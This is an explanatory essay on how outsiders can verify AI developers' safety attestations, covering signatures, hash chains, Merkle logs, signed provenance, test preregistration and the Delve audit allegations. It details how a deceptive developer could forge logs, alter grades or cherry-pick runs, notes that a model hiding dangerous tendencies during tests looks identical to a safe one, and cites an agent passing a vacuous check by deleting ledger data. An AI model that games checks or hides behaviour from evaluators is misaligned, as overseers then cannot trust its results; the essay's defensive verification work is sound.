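# Verifying AI developers' safety attestations: from surface checks to substantive assurance

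## What a safety attestation says and what it would take to verify it

A safety attestation is a signed statement by an AI developer, or by someone acting for it, that the developer carried out a stated safety step and got a stated result. The step might be training a model to refuse dangerous requests, testing it before release, or holding a meeting at which the right people approved the launch. Anyone can check the statement's form in seconds, but checking whether it is true is much harder, mainly because the developer holds nearly all the evidence.

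The term comes from product certification. Electropedia's *attestation* (2013), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, follows the standard ISO/IEC 17000 in defining an attestation as the issue of a statement, after a review and a decision, that a product or process has demonstrably met specified requirements. A caveat to the definition is that the statement gives no legal guarantee by itself. The 2020 edition of the standard, whose wording appears in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, keeps the caveat and distinguishes a declaration, which a company makes about itself, from a certification, which an independent body makes about the company. Most of what AI developers publish about their own safety work consists of declarations.

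*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier developers as companies that train the most capable general-purpose models from scratch or significantly extend what an existing one can do. A firm that only builds a product on someone else's model does not count. A verifier is anyone or anything that checks an attestation, such as a regulator, a customer or a program. An auditor is an outside organisation that the developer engages, or an authority appoints, to examine the developer and report on it. A customer's script that checks a signature is therefore a verifier but not an auditor. A surface check, like the script's, covers only form: whether the signature is valid, the file fingerprint matches, every field is filled in and the figures add up. A substantive check draws on evidence that the developer could not have freely chosen or made up, and such evidence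 is hard to obtain.

Outsiders increasingly encounter safety attestations. Developers publish safety frameworks (standing policies on how they test and safeguard powerful models) and system cards (reports released with a new model that summarise its test results), but details of how a developer reached those results can be scant, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois' SB 315 will require large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. On 29 September 2026, executives of six AI companies also signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for an independent external auditor or evaluator, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports. But according to Charnock and colleagues,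 outside testers usually send questions to a saved version of the model through a remote interface, with no access to the live systems in which the company trains, monitors and uses it.

### One attestation, four clauses

Suppose a developer, call it Alder, releases a new model and signs an attestation with four clauses:

- (a) Safety fine-tuning ran for 10,000 steps on a named dataset.
- (b) On a hazard test of 1,000 tasks, the failure rate was under 2%.
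- (c) The model and filter that Alder tested are the model and filter that it deploys.
- (d) The release board saw the results before it approved the release.

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works. Each step slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Each task in the hazard test is a request for help with something dangerous, such as making a nerve agent. The model fails the task if it helps, so "under 2%" allows at most 19 failures. The filter is a separate program that blocks dangerous requests and answers.

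The four clauses are different kinds of claim, so there is no reason to expect one method to check them all. Clause (a) describes a computation, which someone could in principle rerun. Clause (b) reports a measurement, clause (c) states that two things are the same, and clause (d) describes what a few people had available to them on a particular day.

### Five questions

Whether Alder's attestation deserves belief breaks up into five questions. It is tempting to answer an easy one and assume the rest.

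An attestation is *authentic* if Alder issued the text and nobody has changed it since. Cryptography handles this well. According to *Digital Signatures*, a page from the US standards agency NIST, a valid signature gives assurance only that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. The prototype in *AIBoMGen* (2026) applies this to training records. An engineer submits a training job and gets back a signed record, and a verifier can later check the record's format, its signature and the fingerprints of the files. If everything matches, the verifier has the original record, but the check doesn't cover the quality of the dataset. *Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), a paper on machine-readable risk labels for AI, separates integrity (nobody has altered the reported values since signing) from truthfulness (the developer really ran the evaluation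 on a representative, unmanipulated test set). A signature establishes only integrity, so if someone at Alder types 1.4% where the test gave 6%, the signature will still verify.

*Is it complete?* Suppose the 1.4% is real, but Alder ran the hazard test five times with slightly different settings, and the other four runs came out between 3% and 6%. Every figure in the attestation is genuine, but the reader is still misled. Financial auditors treat this as a separate matter from fabrication. *AS 1105*, the standard on audit evidence from PCAOB, the board that oversees the auditors of US listed companies, distinguishes "occurrence" (the recorded transactions took place) from "completeness" (everything that belongs in the accounts is there). An auditor tests occurrence by starting from an entry and looking for the event, but tests completeness by starting from the events and looking for the entries,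 which requires a source of events other than the company's own list.

*Did the events happen?* A record can cover every run and every step and still include events that never happened. Alder might have stopped fine-tuning at step 4,000, when the computing budget ran out, and then generated plausible log lines for the other 6,000 steps. A verifier who only looks for gaps would miss this, because the log has an entry for every step.

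*Does it concern the model now in use?* Suppose the training and the test both took place in March, as Alder described. In April an engineer loosens the filter because customers are complaining about refusals. The weights are the same and the March results are real, but the product now behaves differently. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. The things they list that can change around an unchanged model include the developer's standing instructions to it, its filters, the tools it can use, and the rules that send some users' requests to a different model. They also describe "portfolio blindness", where an auditor correctly finds the flagship product well controlled but doesn't examine a riskier internal version. Clause (c) was true when Alder signed it, but a customer reading it in May can't tell whether it still is.

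*Was the process good enough to support the safety conclusion?* Even if everything so far checks out for Alder, 15 failures in 1,000 tasks is a rate of 1.5%, so the model would help with about 15,000 of a million dangerous requests of the same kind. That estimate is optimistic because it assumes real requests resemble the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under human control, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure such results mean much outside the test settings. Evaluators also need enough time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before release but got four. Under the disclosure standard SecureBio uses, 20 or more are often necessary. The statement "An outside expert tested the model before release" would have been true of Astra,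 authentic and about the right model, but readers can judge how much the test was worth only because SecureBio published the conditions.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model that hides a dangerous tendency during testing leaves the same record of behaviour as one without it. Adding test tasks does not help, since the two records stay identical. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if no independent party can reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong sort to support the claim. A fragile claim may well be true. They also note that a developer can satisfy a statute by attesting to its own process while the underlying claim remains nearly impossible to check. Looking inside the model may help. They cite work in which simple classifiers that read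 a model's internal activity caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones, but this required access to the model's internals, which independent verifiers do not have under current rules.

Behavioural tests can still support some claims. Seth and Sankarapu accept them as sufficient evidence that a capability is present, or that a bias stays within stated bounds, and Mallen thinks evaluators now have fairly strong evidence that current models are not gaming their tasks for very long-term goals. Clause (b) is checkable if it is read narrowly, as a failure rate on 1,000 particular tasks, but readers would be wrong to take it to mean "this model is safe".

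### Hashes, signatures, commitments and proofs

A *hash* is a short string of fixed length that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Under a good modern scheme, nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share a hash. For example, suppose Alder publishes the hash of its fine-tuning dataset in March. An auditor who receives a dataset in June computes its hash and compares the two to see whether it is the same file.

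For a *digital signature*, the signer computes a value from the document with a secret key, and everyone else checks that value with a matching public key. Example: a customer uses Alder's public key to confirm that the attestation came from the holder of Alder's secret key. (If a thief has the key, the thief's statements will verify too.)

A *commitment* is a short value, usually a hash, that fixes data in advance without revealing it. For example, if Alder sends the auditor a commitment to the full log of its 1,000 hazard-test answers on Monday, it cannot later change the log without the auditor noticing. A hash alone doesn't always hide the data. If Alder committed to only the number of failures, there would be just 1,001 possibilities, and the auditor could hash each one and find the match. To prevent this, the developer adds a long random number to the data before hashing and reveals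 that number when it reveals the data.

A *challenge* is a question or random selection that the verifier reveals only after the developer has committed. For example, on Tuesday the auditor draws tasks 17, 402 and 866 at random and asks Alder to open those parts of the log. If Alder knew the selection before committing, the check would be nearly worthless, because Alder could tidy up those three entries and leave the rest a mess. Goldreich (2008) explains in *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, a primer on the mathematics of such exchanges, that if the party making the claim (the prover) can predict the verifier's questions, it can write out convincing answers beforehand, so the interaction adds nothing to a written document.

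A checking procedure needs two properties, *soundness* and *completeness*. It is sound if the verifier accepts a false claim with at most a stated small probability, whatever the prover tries. It is complete if a prover with a true claim can get it accepted. Both are necessary, since a verifier could achieve perfect soundness by rejecting everything, or perfect completeness by accepting everything. In the basic definition Goldreich gives, the verifier always accepts a true claim from a prover who follows the procedure, and rejects a false one with probability at least 1/2. Repeating the procedure *k* times with fresh random choices cuts the chance of being fooled to at most 2<sup>−*k*</sup>. A false training claim therefore has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten rounds, and less than a one in a million chance of passing twenty. If Alder really did run all 10,000 steps, a complete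 procedure would not reject its claim just because the auditor's chips round numbers slightly differently.

(This completeness has nothing to do with the accountants' completeness, which is about omissions. The two fields happened to pick the same word.)

A proof's soundness applies only to the exact claim being proved. A soundness error of one in a million for the claim "the committed log contains 10,000 valid training steps" gives no protection against a second log that the claim doesn't cover.

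### Four kinds of developer

Goldreich observes that a verifier who trusts the prover needs no proof. How much proof a verifier needs depends on the kind of company making the attestation, and there are roughly four kinds.

Alder may be honest but mistaken. For example, its grading script might have a bug that counts garbled answers as refusals, so everyone at Alder believes the failure rate is 1.4% when it is actually 6%. In that case, Alder will hand over whatever an auditor asks for, and an auditor who grades the answers independently will find the bug.

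Alder may instead be careless. Perhaps nobody compared the live filter with the tested one, and somebody filled in the board's checklist a week after the launch because the form required it. Staff may still tell an auditor in good faith that the company always follows the procedure. Under PCAOB rules, staff's answers alone are not sufficient evidence, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is generally considered more reliable than second-hand evidence. For clause (d), the auditor would therefore look for the board's original papers and check their dates.

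Suppose Alder ran the test five times and reported only the best run. Its report would be true but selective. Wasi and colleagues use the term "compliance theater" for practices like this, such as disclosing flattering metrics or evaluating on cherry-picked test sets. Grading the reported run again would only confirm the result, so the auditor needs to learn about the other four runs.

Finally, Alder may be deliberately deceptive. It might invent logs, show the auditor one model while serving customers another, and plan around whatever checks it expects. Brundage and colleagues treat deception as harder to detect than error. They propose four assurance levels for audits, and the lower two can catch sloppiness and cherry-picking but are unlikely to catch fraud.

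The four Alders look the same from outside because they sign the same attestation with the same kind of key, and a large company may be careless in one team and selective in another. Designing every check against a deceiver is the cautious response. It is right for soundness, but it doesn't automatically address the milder cases. For example, a flawless cryptographic proof that Alder ran the buggy grading script on exactly those 1,000 answers would support the favourable 1.4% failure rate without fixing the bug that affects it.

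## How false attestations pass surface checks

A customer who receives Alder's attestation can run a script over it in a few seconds. The script verifies the signature with Alder's public key, recomputes the hash of each attached file and looks for blank fields. It also confirms that the required attachments (a training log, a test log and the board's minutes) are present, redoes the arithmetic, and checks that training is dated before testing and testing before launch. An attestation can pass all six checks even if all four of its clauses are false.

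Suppose Alder is the deceptive kind of developer:

| Clause | What Alder sends | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Fine-tuning | A log with 10,000 numbered entries | Training stopped at step 4,000, and a program wrote the other 6,000 entries |
| (b) Hazard test | 1,000 graded answers, 14 of them marked as failures | The model failed 60 tasks, and someone changed 46 grades |
| (c) Same model and filter | Matching hashes, labelled "tested" and "deployed" | Alder computed both sets from the tested version, and users get a different filter |
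| (d) Release board | Minutes dated two days before the launch | The board never met, and an assistant filled in a template a week after the launch |

Alder invented the results before it did any hashing or signing, so every hash matches its file and the signature is genuine. The reported failure rate is also consistent with the reported counts, since 14 failures in 1,000 is 1.4%. The script has no bug, and a customer who reruns it will get the same six passes.

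### Six ways to be false

Most of Alder's file is *invented evidence*, meaning records of things that never happened. Inventing records can take little work, since a short program can write 6,000 log lines. A forger can even make the statistics of a training run look genuine.

*Copied text* may be true of something else. For example, Alder might take the safety report for its previous model and change the name and the date. A reader who has both reports will probably notice at once, which makes copying easier to catch than invention, but a reader who has only the new report has little chance of noticing.

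*Omitted bad results*, like the four hazard-test runs that a selective Alder kept to itself, leave nothing in the file to examine. Some checks are even easier to pass when information is left out. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, a paper on software that checks the work of AI agents, use "vacuity" for a check that passes when what it should check is missing. One of their own checks required that debits equal credits in a ledger and that every transaction have a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so the easiest way for an agent to pass was to delete all the transactions. They found 47 vacuous checks in code that had already passed review. A safety form that requires a root-cause analysis for every recorded incident has the same flaw, because a developer that records no incidents meets the requirement without analysing anything.

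Verifiers can fix this by requiring that the material exist and, when they know how much there should be, requiring that amount. For a test with 1,000 tasks, they can insist on 1,000 answers. Incidents are harder to check this way because nobody knows in advance how many there will be.

An attestation can also mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Alder might run the hazard test on a version of its model that refuses almost everything, then release a version that refuses less under the same product name. If the attestation gives only that name, Alder can truthfully state that "Alder's model failed 1.4% of tasks" even though customers use a different model from the one tested.

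The test may also be *too narrow for the conclusion*. Perhaps Alder concludes that the model resists requests for help with weapons, but all 1,000 tasks were single questions in English. The model may resist much less well in Welsh, or after an hour of conversation. Wasi and colleagues give a sample risk label for a hospital triage system whose data came from clinical notes in EU hospitals. One line warns that nobody has validated the system for children. If the developer replaced that line with a more harmless statement, the label would be just as complete.

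An *out-of-date result* was accurate at the time of the test but no longer is. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal note on relying on security reports, advises readers to ask when the testing took place and what has changed since. A script can reject results past an expiry date, but it can't detect an earlier change, such as an engineer loosening the filter the day after the test.

### When the subject supplies the answer

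Bhardwaj and colleagues give a short proof that a better form can't catch false attestations as long as the party under scrutiny controls the values on the form.

Let *s* be the subject of a check, here Alder with its model and records. The check extracts a value *f*(*s*), such as the reported failure rate, and applies a criterion *Q* to it, such as "under 2%". Bhardwaj and colleagues call the check *self-attested* if *s* can control what *f* returns whether or not *s* has the property being checked. They prove that for any self-attested check, some subject passes without having the property.

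1. Take a subject *s*\* that lacks the property, such as a developer whose model fails 6% of tasks.
2. Some value must satisfy *Q*, because otherwise the check would pass nobody.
3. Since *s*\* controls *f*(*s*\*), it can set it to that value, say 1.4%.
4. *Q* accepts the value, so *s*\* passes.

If a regulator now tightens the limit from 2% to 0.5%, Step 2 still holds, so the liar reports 0.4% and passes, while an honest developer with a true rate of 1.5% now fails. Requiring more fields, or fields that agree with each other, doesn't stop the liar either, because a forger who controls all the documents can submit any set that the regulator would accept from an honest developer.

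The proposition covers whether some violator can pass, but not how many will try. Forging 1,000 consistent answers takes more work than typing one percentage, so a longer form may deter a careless or half-hearted cheat. But most of that work is generating text, which AI developers are well equipped to do.

It helps to change *f* so that the value comes from a source the subject doesn't control. For clause (a), the auditor could ask the company that rents Alder its computers how many hours of processing Alder used in March. If the hours are enough for only 4,000 steps, Alder would need to explain the shortfall. The source has to be independent in fact, so a data centre owned by Alder's parent company would be a poor source. The evidence also has to be relevant to the claim. A bill for enough hours would show only that the machines were running, possibly on something other than safety training.

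Bhardwaj and colleagues found three self-attested checks in their own system, in parts that shared no code. One rule required every "pass" verdict to come with a non-empty explanation, but the software tested for emptiness by running a routine that belonged to the explanation itself. A doctored explanation could carry a routine that returned "looks-fine" for blank text. The fix was to run the system's own routine instead. Another check tested an installer against a stand-in for the user's computer that accepted every installation, including ones that real computers refuse.

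The third concerned a log of which checker had approved each piece of work. The software read the checker's identity from a label that the checker could rewrite, then stored it in the log, where a chain of hashes would have preserved a false label perfectly. Bhardwaj and colleagues remark that whoever wrote the three checks could have proved the proposition on request. The hard part is noticing which values the subject controls, because a line of code that reads a trustworthy value looks just like one that reads an untrustworthy one.

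### The Delve case

In March 2026, an anonymous investigation accused Delve of helping to produce false attestations in bulk. Delve sells software that helps companies get through security audits, especially SOC 2 audits. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security measures. For a Type II report, the accountants must also test whether the measures worked over a period of months. Companies show these reports to their customers much as Alder shows its attestation.

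The accuser, who writes as DeepDelver and claims to work for a former Delve client, published the post on 18 March (Sherry, *The Delve Scandal*, *Inc.*). DeepDelver analysed 575 files leaked through a publicly accessible spreadsheet and counted 494 SOC 2 reports among them, many still in draft (*Delve*, 2026). Allegedly, 493 of the 494 reports contained the same sentence about security software on staff computers, and 492 shared a grammatical mistake.

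The 259 Type II reports allegedly had identical test procedures and identical conclusions. In each one, the auditor could not test the client's handling of security incidents because there had been none, and the sentence explaining this was missing the same word every time. The reports also implied that none of the 259 clients had lost a customer or significantly changed its key staff during the audit.

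DeepDelver's most serious allegation is that some clients' draft reports already contained the auditor's verdict, tests and test results before the clients had supplied their signature, company description or network diagram. If so, somebody wrote the conclusions before an auditor could have examined the systems the reports were supposed to describe. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) adds that, according to the allegations, some conclusions predated the end of the observation period, and some controls were counted as effective although evidence on access reviews or logging was missing.

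Other allegations closely match the list above. Delve's board meeting form came with the minutes already written, from the approval of the previous minutes to succession planning, leaving the client to add the attendees and a date. DeepDelver admits that their own employer used the form to record a meeting that never took place. Another client, a subsidiary of a listed company, wrote its own detailed description and stated that the audit covered five sets of criteria, but the tests in its report covered only one.

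According to Corporate Compliance Insights, some large technology companies appear to have accepted these documents when vetting suppliers, and at least one public company reportedly cited its audited status in filings with the US securities regulator.

Delve denies the allegations. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve writes that it issues no audit reports and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and sign the final reports. It says overlapping language is normal because most modern compliance platforms let clients adopt a fixed set of controls based on common standards. Delve adds that the minutes and policies are templates for clients to edit, not evidence.

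That answer reasonably explains the shared wording, since two firms that lock their laptops in the same way may truthfully describe it in the same words. But common standards don't explain why 259 audits would have identical results. Delve says customers receive a draft to edit before the auditors test anything, so it matters whether the auditors then rewrote the conclusions. DeepDelver compared one client's draft with the final report, found that the only difference was a digital signature, and claims that the same holds for the other clients in the spreadsheet.

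In early April, Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, published a second reply, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*. He apologised to customers and conceded that the company had fallen short of its own standards as it grew. He said Delve would remove some audit firms from its network, offer free re-audits and halt any automation that interacts with audits. But he also wrote that an attacker had bought the product under false pretences, copied the spreadsheet and mixed fabricated claims with data taken out of context. Both sides therefore agree that the spreadsheet came from Delve but disagree about what it proves. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that backed Delve, has since parted ways with the company, according to Infinity Compliance.

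No court or professional body appears to have ruled on the allegations as of early December 2026. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, has addressed the general problem without naming Delve. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, it issued an alert in May 2026 to peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other firms' work. Under the alert, a firm's work does not meet professional standards if the firm doesn't fit its audits to each client's risks and its reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests come out identical. The AICPA also warned that reading one file is often not enough, so a reviewer who sees signs of trouble, such as an implausibly fast audit, may compare several files (often about five) from different partners.

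Comparing the reports can expose a forgery that reading one report would miss, because no client controls what the other clients' reports contain. The comparison takes little work, but it catches only copying. A forger who had a language model write 494 different reports would get past it.

### What a hash can expose

The dispute over Delve is about what the auditors did before they signed, so better cryptography would not have settled it. Cryptography would have protected the reports' integrity without establishing their truthfulness, a distinction Wasi and colleagues draw in their August 2026 paper. They propose "risk manifests", standard machine-readable files in which developers would report a system's data sources, biases, energy use and limitations. They call the signed manifest a "minimum verifiable baseline" and leave truthfulness to independent auditors, who can rerun the evaluation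 on the dataset whose hash the manifest contains.

In Alder's case, this would expose the altered grades. The auditor obtains the 1,000 tasks, confirms that their hash matches the manifest, runs the model on them and finds a failure rate of about 6%. But suppose Alder had picked the 1,000 easiest tasks out of 5,000. The hash would still match, and the auditor's run would reproduce Alder's 1.4%. To check whether the test set is representative, the auditor needs tasks that Alder didn't choose.

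Wasi and colleagues propose further defences against developers who aim only to pass. A developer would have to explain why it selected a particular metric, and it could lose its certificate if monitoring results after release diverged from the certified values. Outsiders could also make spot checks on the live system. The developer writes the explanation, so it could tailor it to pass, and it could do the same with the monitoring data if it collects them. Spot checks are more promising, as long as the developer can't recognise them and treat them differently from ordinary use.

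In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, a proposal from January 2026, Saparning (2026) describes a certificate that would permit an AI system to operate in a given place for a given purpose. Before scoring, the software checks that all the required evidence is present, correctly hashed and internally consistent, which is roughly what the customer's script does. Saparning claims more for hashes, however, and lists fake audits among the frauds that this design prevents, on the grounds that a hash mismatch would expose them.

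A hash check only detects changes made after a report's hash is registered, so whether it catches a fake audit depends on how the audit was faked. If an auditor registers the hash of a genuine report and Alder later changes 6% to 1.4% in its own copy, the hashes differ and expose the change. If Alder writes the whole report itself and puts an auditor's name on it, the hash matches, because Alder computed it from the forgery. The missing signature may still expose the forgery, since Saparning also requires signed audit packages. But if a real auditor signs a report without having tested anything, the hash matches and the signature is valid. DeepDelver accuses Delve's auditors of essentially this.

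Saparning similarly claims that the check for sufficient evidence stops selective disclosure. The check would stop Alder from leaving out a required type of document. However, one favourable test run satisfies a requirement for a test report, and there is no field for the other four. Saparning's certificates can lapse or be revoked if evidence turns out to be inaccurate, but somebody has to find the inaccuracy first.

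### What surface checks do well

Surface checks are still worth running because they take almost no effort and a failure is informative. Some of the leaked Delve drafts allegedly contained errors that a script could catch in seconds. One draft had one accounting firm's cover and another firm's licence number, and some had strings like "sdf" where the client's name should be. The claim to have passed an audit on five sets of criteria is also inconsistent with the rest of the same document, which shows tests on only one.

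Suppose a regulator receives 100 attestations, of which 12 are false and sloppy and 8 are false and carefully made. If a script rejects the 12 sloppy ones, the share of false attestations drops from 20% to about 9%, and the regulator's auditors can focus on the 88 that remain. Treating those 88 as verified would be a mistake, because the 8 false ones come from the developers who took the most trouble to deceive.

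A signature also ties a named signer to a fixed statement. If Alder signs "under 2%" in March, it can't claim in September that it wrote "under 10%", or that the figure was about an older model whose hash differs from the one in the attestation. This matters when evidence emerges from elsewhere, for example from an employee who kept the original grades. In November 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued the companies behind the chatbot Grok (Robinson, 2026, *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety*). The states allege that the companies told users their safeguards were effective while Grok was producing sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. Virginia's case rests entirely on alleged misrepresentation and concealment. In such a dispute, a signed and dated attestation establishes what the company said and when, leaving the states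 to prove that it was false.

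## Tamper-evident records and the search for omissions

A signed attestation shows what Alder claimed on one day. Most of what an auditor wants to check happened during the earlier weeks of training and testing, and Alder has had plenty of time since then to edit its files. A tamper-evident log is a list of records that lets anyone who kept a short value computed from an earlier version detect later edits to it. Such logs are cheap, and web browsers have relied on them for years. But they can't reveal records that Alder never made, so auditors need evidence from outside the log to detect those omissions.

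### Chains and trees

The simplest design is a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Say Alder's training program writes one entry for each of its 10,000 steps. If someone later edits entry 4,000, its hash no longer matches the value stored in entry 4,001. Correcting entry 4,001 breaks the match with entry 4,002, and so on to the end. The hash of the last entry is therefore a commitment to the whole log.

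Alder can still recompute all the later entries, however, which takes a laptop less than a second. The chain only helps if an outsider already holds a recent hash. If Alder sends the latest hash to its auditor every evening, on Friday afternoon it can still rewrite Friday's entries undetected, but not Thursday's.

Chains are also slow to check. To confirm that entry 402 belongs to a chain of 1,024 entries, the auditor needs data from each of the 622 entries after it. A Merkle tree cuts this to ten hashes.

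Suppose Alder's hazard-test log has 1,024 records: 1,000 graded answers and 24 notes on settings and software. A program hashes each record, then hashes those hashes in pairs to get 512 new ones, then pairs those to get 256, and continues until one hash is left. This is the *root*, and Alder sends it to the auditor on Monday. On Tuesday the auditor asks for record 402. Alder sends the record with ten hashes, which together form an *inclusion proof*, and the auditor does the following:

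1. Hash record 402.
2. Combine the result with the hash of record 401, giving a hash that covers records 401–402.
3. Combine that with the hash covering 403–404, giving one that covers 401–404.
4. Continue in the same way with the hashes covering 405–408, 409–416, 385–400, 417–448, 449–512, 257–384 and 1–256. The result now covers records 1–512.
5. Combine it with the hash covering 513–1,024, and compare the result with Monday's root.

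Ten hashes are enough because each combination doubles the number of records covered, and 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. With the widely used SHA-256 function, they total 320 bytes. A log of a million records would need 20 hashes. If Alder had changed record 402 since Monday, the calculation would produce a different root.

The auditor may also want to know that the log has only grown. Suppose it has 2,048 records by Friday. Alder sends a *consistency proof*, which here is a single hash covering records 1,025–2,048, and the auditor combines it with Monday's root. If the result matches Friday's root, then Friday's log begins with exactly the 1,024 records that Alder had on Monday. Less convenient log sizes require a few more hashes, but the proof stays short.

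### Showing everyone the same log

Alder could also keep two logs, which engineers call a split-view attack. It would show the regulator a log of all five hazard-test runs and show customers a log with only the best run. Both logs would only ever grow, and every inclusion proof would work.

The usual remedy is a *witness*, which transparency.dev's blog post *can i get a witness network* describes as an entity that checks that logs only grow. A witness stores the last root it saw. When Alder publishes a new root, the witness requests a consistency proof and, if the proof holds, adds its own signature. According to the *tlog cosignature* specification, users can require a quorum of these signatures before they trust an inclusion proof.

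Suppose there are five witnesses and the quorum is three. Two conflicting logs would need six signatures between them, so at least one witness must have signed both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. With a quorum of four, at least three witnesses would have to sign both. Customers no longer have to trust Alder to show everyone the same log, but they do have to trust that enough witnesses are independent of Alder. Witnesses also don't check whether the records are true, so they would sign a log of invented test results if everyone was shown the same log.

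### Why this works for web certificates

Certificate Transparency is the established precedent. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it relies on a certificate, a signed statement by a certification authority that a particular key belongs to that site. If an authority issues a certificate for the bank's site to a criminal, by mistake or after a break-in, the criminal can impersonate the bank. Certificate Transparency puts certificates into public logs built from Merkle trees, and the bank can watch those logs for certificates it did not request.

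Browsers are eventually meant to refuse any certificate that is missing from the logs, so certificate authorities will have to log everything they issue (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*). A late draft of the same standard (IETF, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, 2021) also lets anyone who holds a log's signed timestamp for a certificate demand an inclusion proof later, and failure to produce one is evidence that the log is not operating correctly. However, a malicious operator can still maintain parallel versions of a log (Kong, *CTng*, 2026).

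The precedent applies only partly to AI. A certificate is useless until its holder shows it to a browser, so browsers can reject it if it isn't logged, and the bank knows which certificates it requested. By contrast, Alder can learn from a bad test result without showing it to anyone, and no outsider knows that the test took place. A cloud marketplace could refuse to host any model whose hash isn't in a public log, much as browsers do with certificates, but that would not get the four unfavourable test runs into the log.

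### Who signs which step

A log entry is also only as reliable as whoever wrote it. Signed provenance addresses this by having the person or machine that produced a file sign a record of how they produced it. Software developers have tools for this, some of which suit models well.

In-toto is an open framework that covers a whole production process. The project's owner first signs a plan, called a layout, which lists the steps, the keys that may sign each step, and the files that may pass from one step to the next. Whoever carries out a step then signs a record containing the hashes of the files that went in and came out. For Alder, it might look like this:

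| Step | Who signs | What the record contains | What a verifier's policy can require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Data team | Hash of the finished dataset | It is the dataset named in clause (a) |
| Fine-tuning | Training cluster | Hashes of the starting weights, the dataset and the final weights | The dataset hash matches the previous step |
| Hazard test | Evaluation team | Hashes of the weights, the filter, the tasks and the answers | The signer is not on the training team, and the weights are the ones that came out of fine-tuning |
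| Release | Release engineer | Hashes of the weights and filter shipped | Both match what the evaluation team tested |

If the release engineer ships a looser filter, the last check fails unless someone with the evaluation team's key helps cover it up. A layout can also require two people to do a step separately and get the same output.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how hard such a record is to forge. At its first build level, a record exists, but the team that built the software could have written anything in it. At the second, a hosted build service generates and signs the record. At the third, the service must also isolate jobs from one another and keep the signing key away from the job's own code, so an engineer who controls a job can't forge its record. The AIBoMGen prototype applies much the same idea to training jobs. If Alder runs the service that signs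 the records, however, the company could still forge them, even at the third level.

Model signing covers only the finished files. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released version 1.0 of a signing tool in April 2025. The tool hashes every file in a model, lists the hashes and signs the list, so a customer who downloads the model can detect a missing, extra or altered file.

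### Registering a test before running it

Provenance ties a reported test to a particular model, but Alder can still choose which test to report. Suppose Alder claims that its model fails under 2% of dangerous requests, but the true rate is 2.5%. A run of 1,000 fresh tasks will still produce 19 or fewer failures about 13% of the time. If Alder runs the test five times, the chance that at least one run passes is about 50%. With 20 runs, it is about 94%.

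Registration reveals runs that Alder doesn't report. Before each test, Alder enters a plan in a witnessed log. The plan contains hashes of the model, tasks and grading script, along with the settings, pass mark and number of runs. Every reported result must refer to a plan, so a reader who finds five plans and one result will ask about the other four. A verifier's policy should probably count a registered run with no result as a failure unless Alder can explain it. Otherwise, Alder would have an incentive to stop unpromising runs partway through and claim they crashed. The plan also stops Alder from changing the pass mark or dropping inconvenient tasks after seeing the model's answers.

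All of this works only if Alder must register every run. If registration is voluntary, Alder can run the test 20 times in private, pick the best run, register a plan that describes it, and publish the result a week later. The log then contains one plan followed by one result, as it would for an honest developer.

Medicine had the same problem with clinical trials. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish new trials that weren't registered before the first patient enrolled, and researchers comply because they want to publish. For hazard tests, whoever holds the tasks is best placed to enforce registration. If an outside evaluator keeps the tasks secret and releases a new set only after Alder registers a test plan, Alder can rehearse on other tasks as often as it likes but gets only one attempt at the new set, so its chance of passing by luck returns to 13%. The evaluator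 has to keep writing new tasks, which is expensive when each one needs an expert in nerve agents.

### Records that nobody made

A log can be append-only, witnessed and signed at every step and still omit most of what happened. Other kinds of verification face the same problem. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* (University of Oxford AI governance initiative, July 2025) that a state can easily demonstrate an AI capability it has but will struggle to demonstrate that it lacks one. In the verification regimes they describe, inspectors start with declarations, because these are limited in number and make concrete claims, and separately look for omissions and inconsistencies. Inspectors can also make use of the finite supply of some inputs. If Alder has 1,000 chips and can account for 950 of them all month, any undeclared project had to fit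 on the other 50.

To turn this into an accounting exercise, the auditor needs an estimate of the total. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) adopts a formula from earlier work by Heim and colleagues:

*compute* = *peak operations per second* × *utilisation* × *active seconds* × *number of chips*

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Suppose Alder rents 1,000 chips for 30 days, each with a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. At full speed, they could perform 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. If utilisation was between 35% and 45%, they performed between 0.91 and 1.17 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Alder's logged jobs add up to 0.80 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which leaves between 0.11 and 0.37 × 10<sup>24</sup> unexplained. The higher figure would be enough to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and the lower one would not. This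 range of utilisation is therefore too wide to establish whether a training run of that size could be missing from the log.

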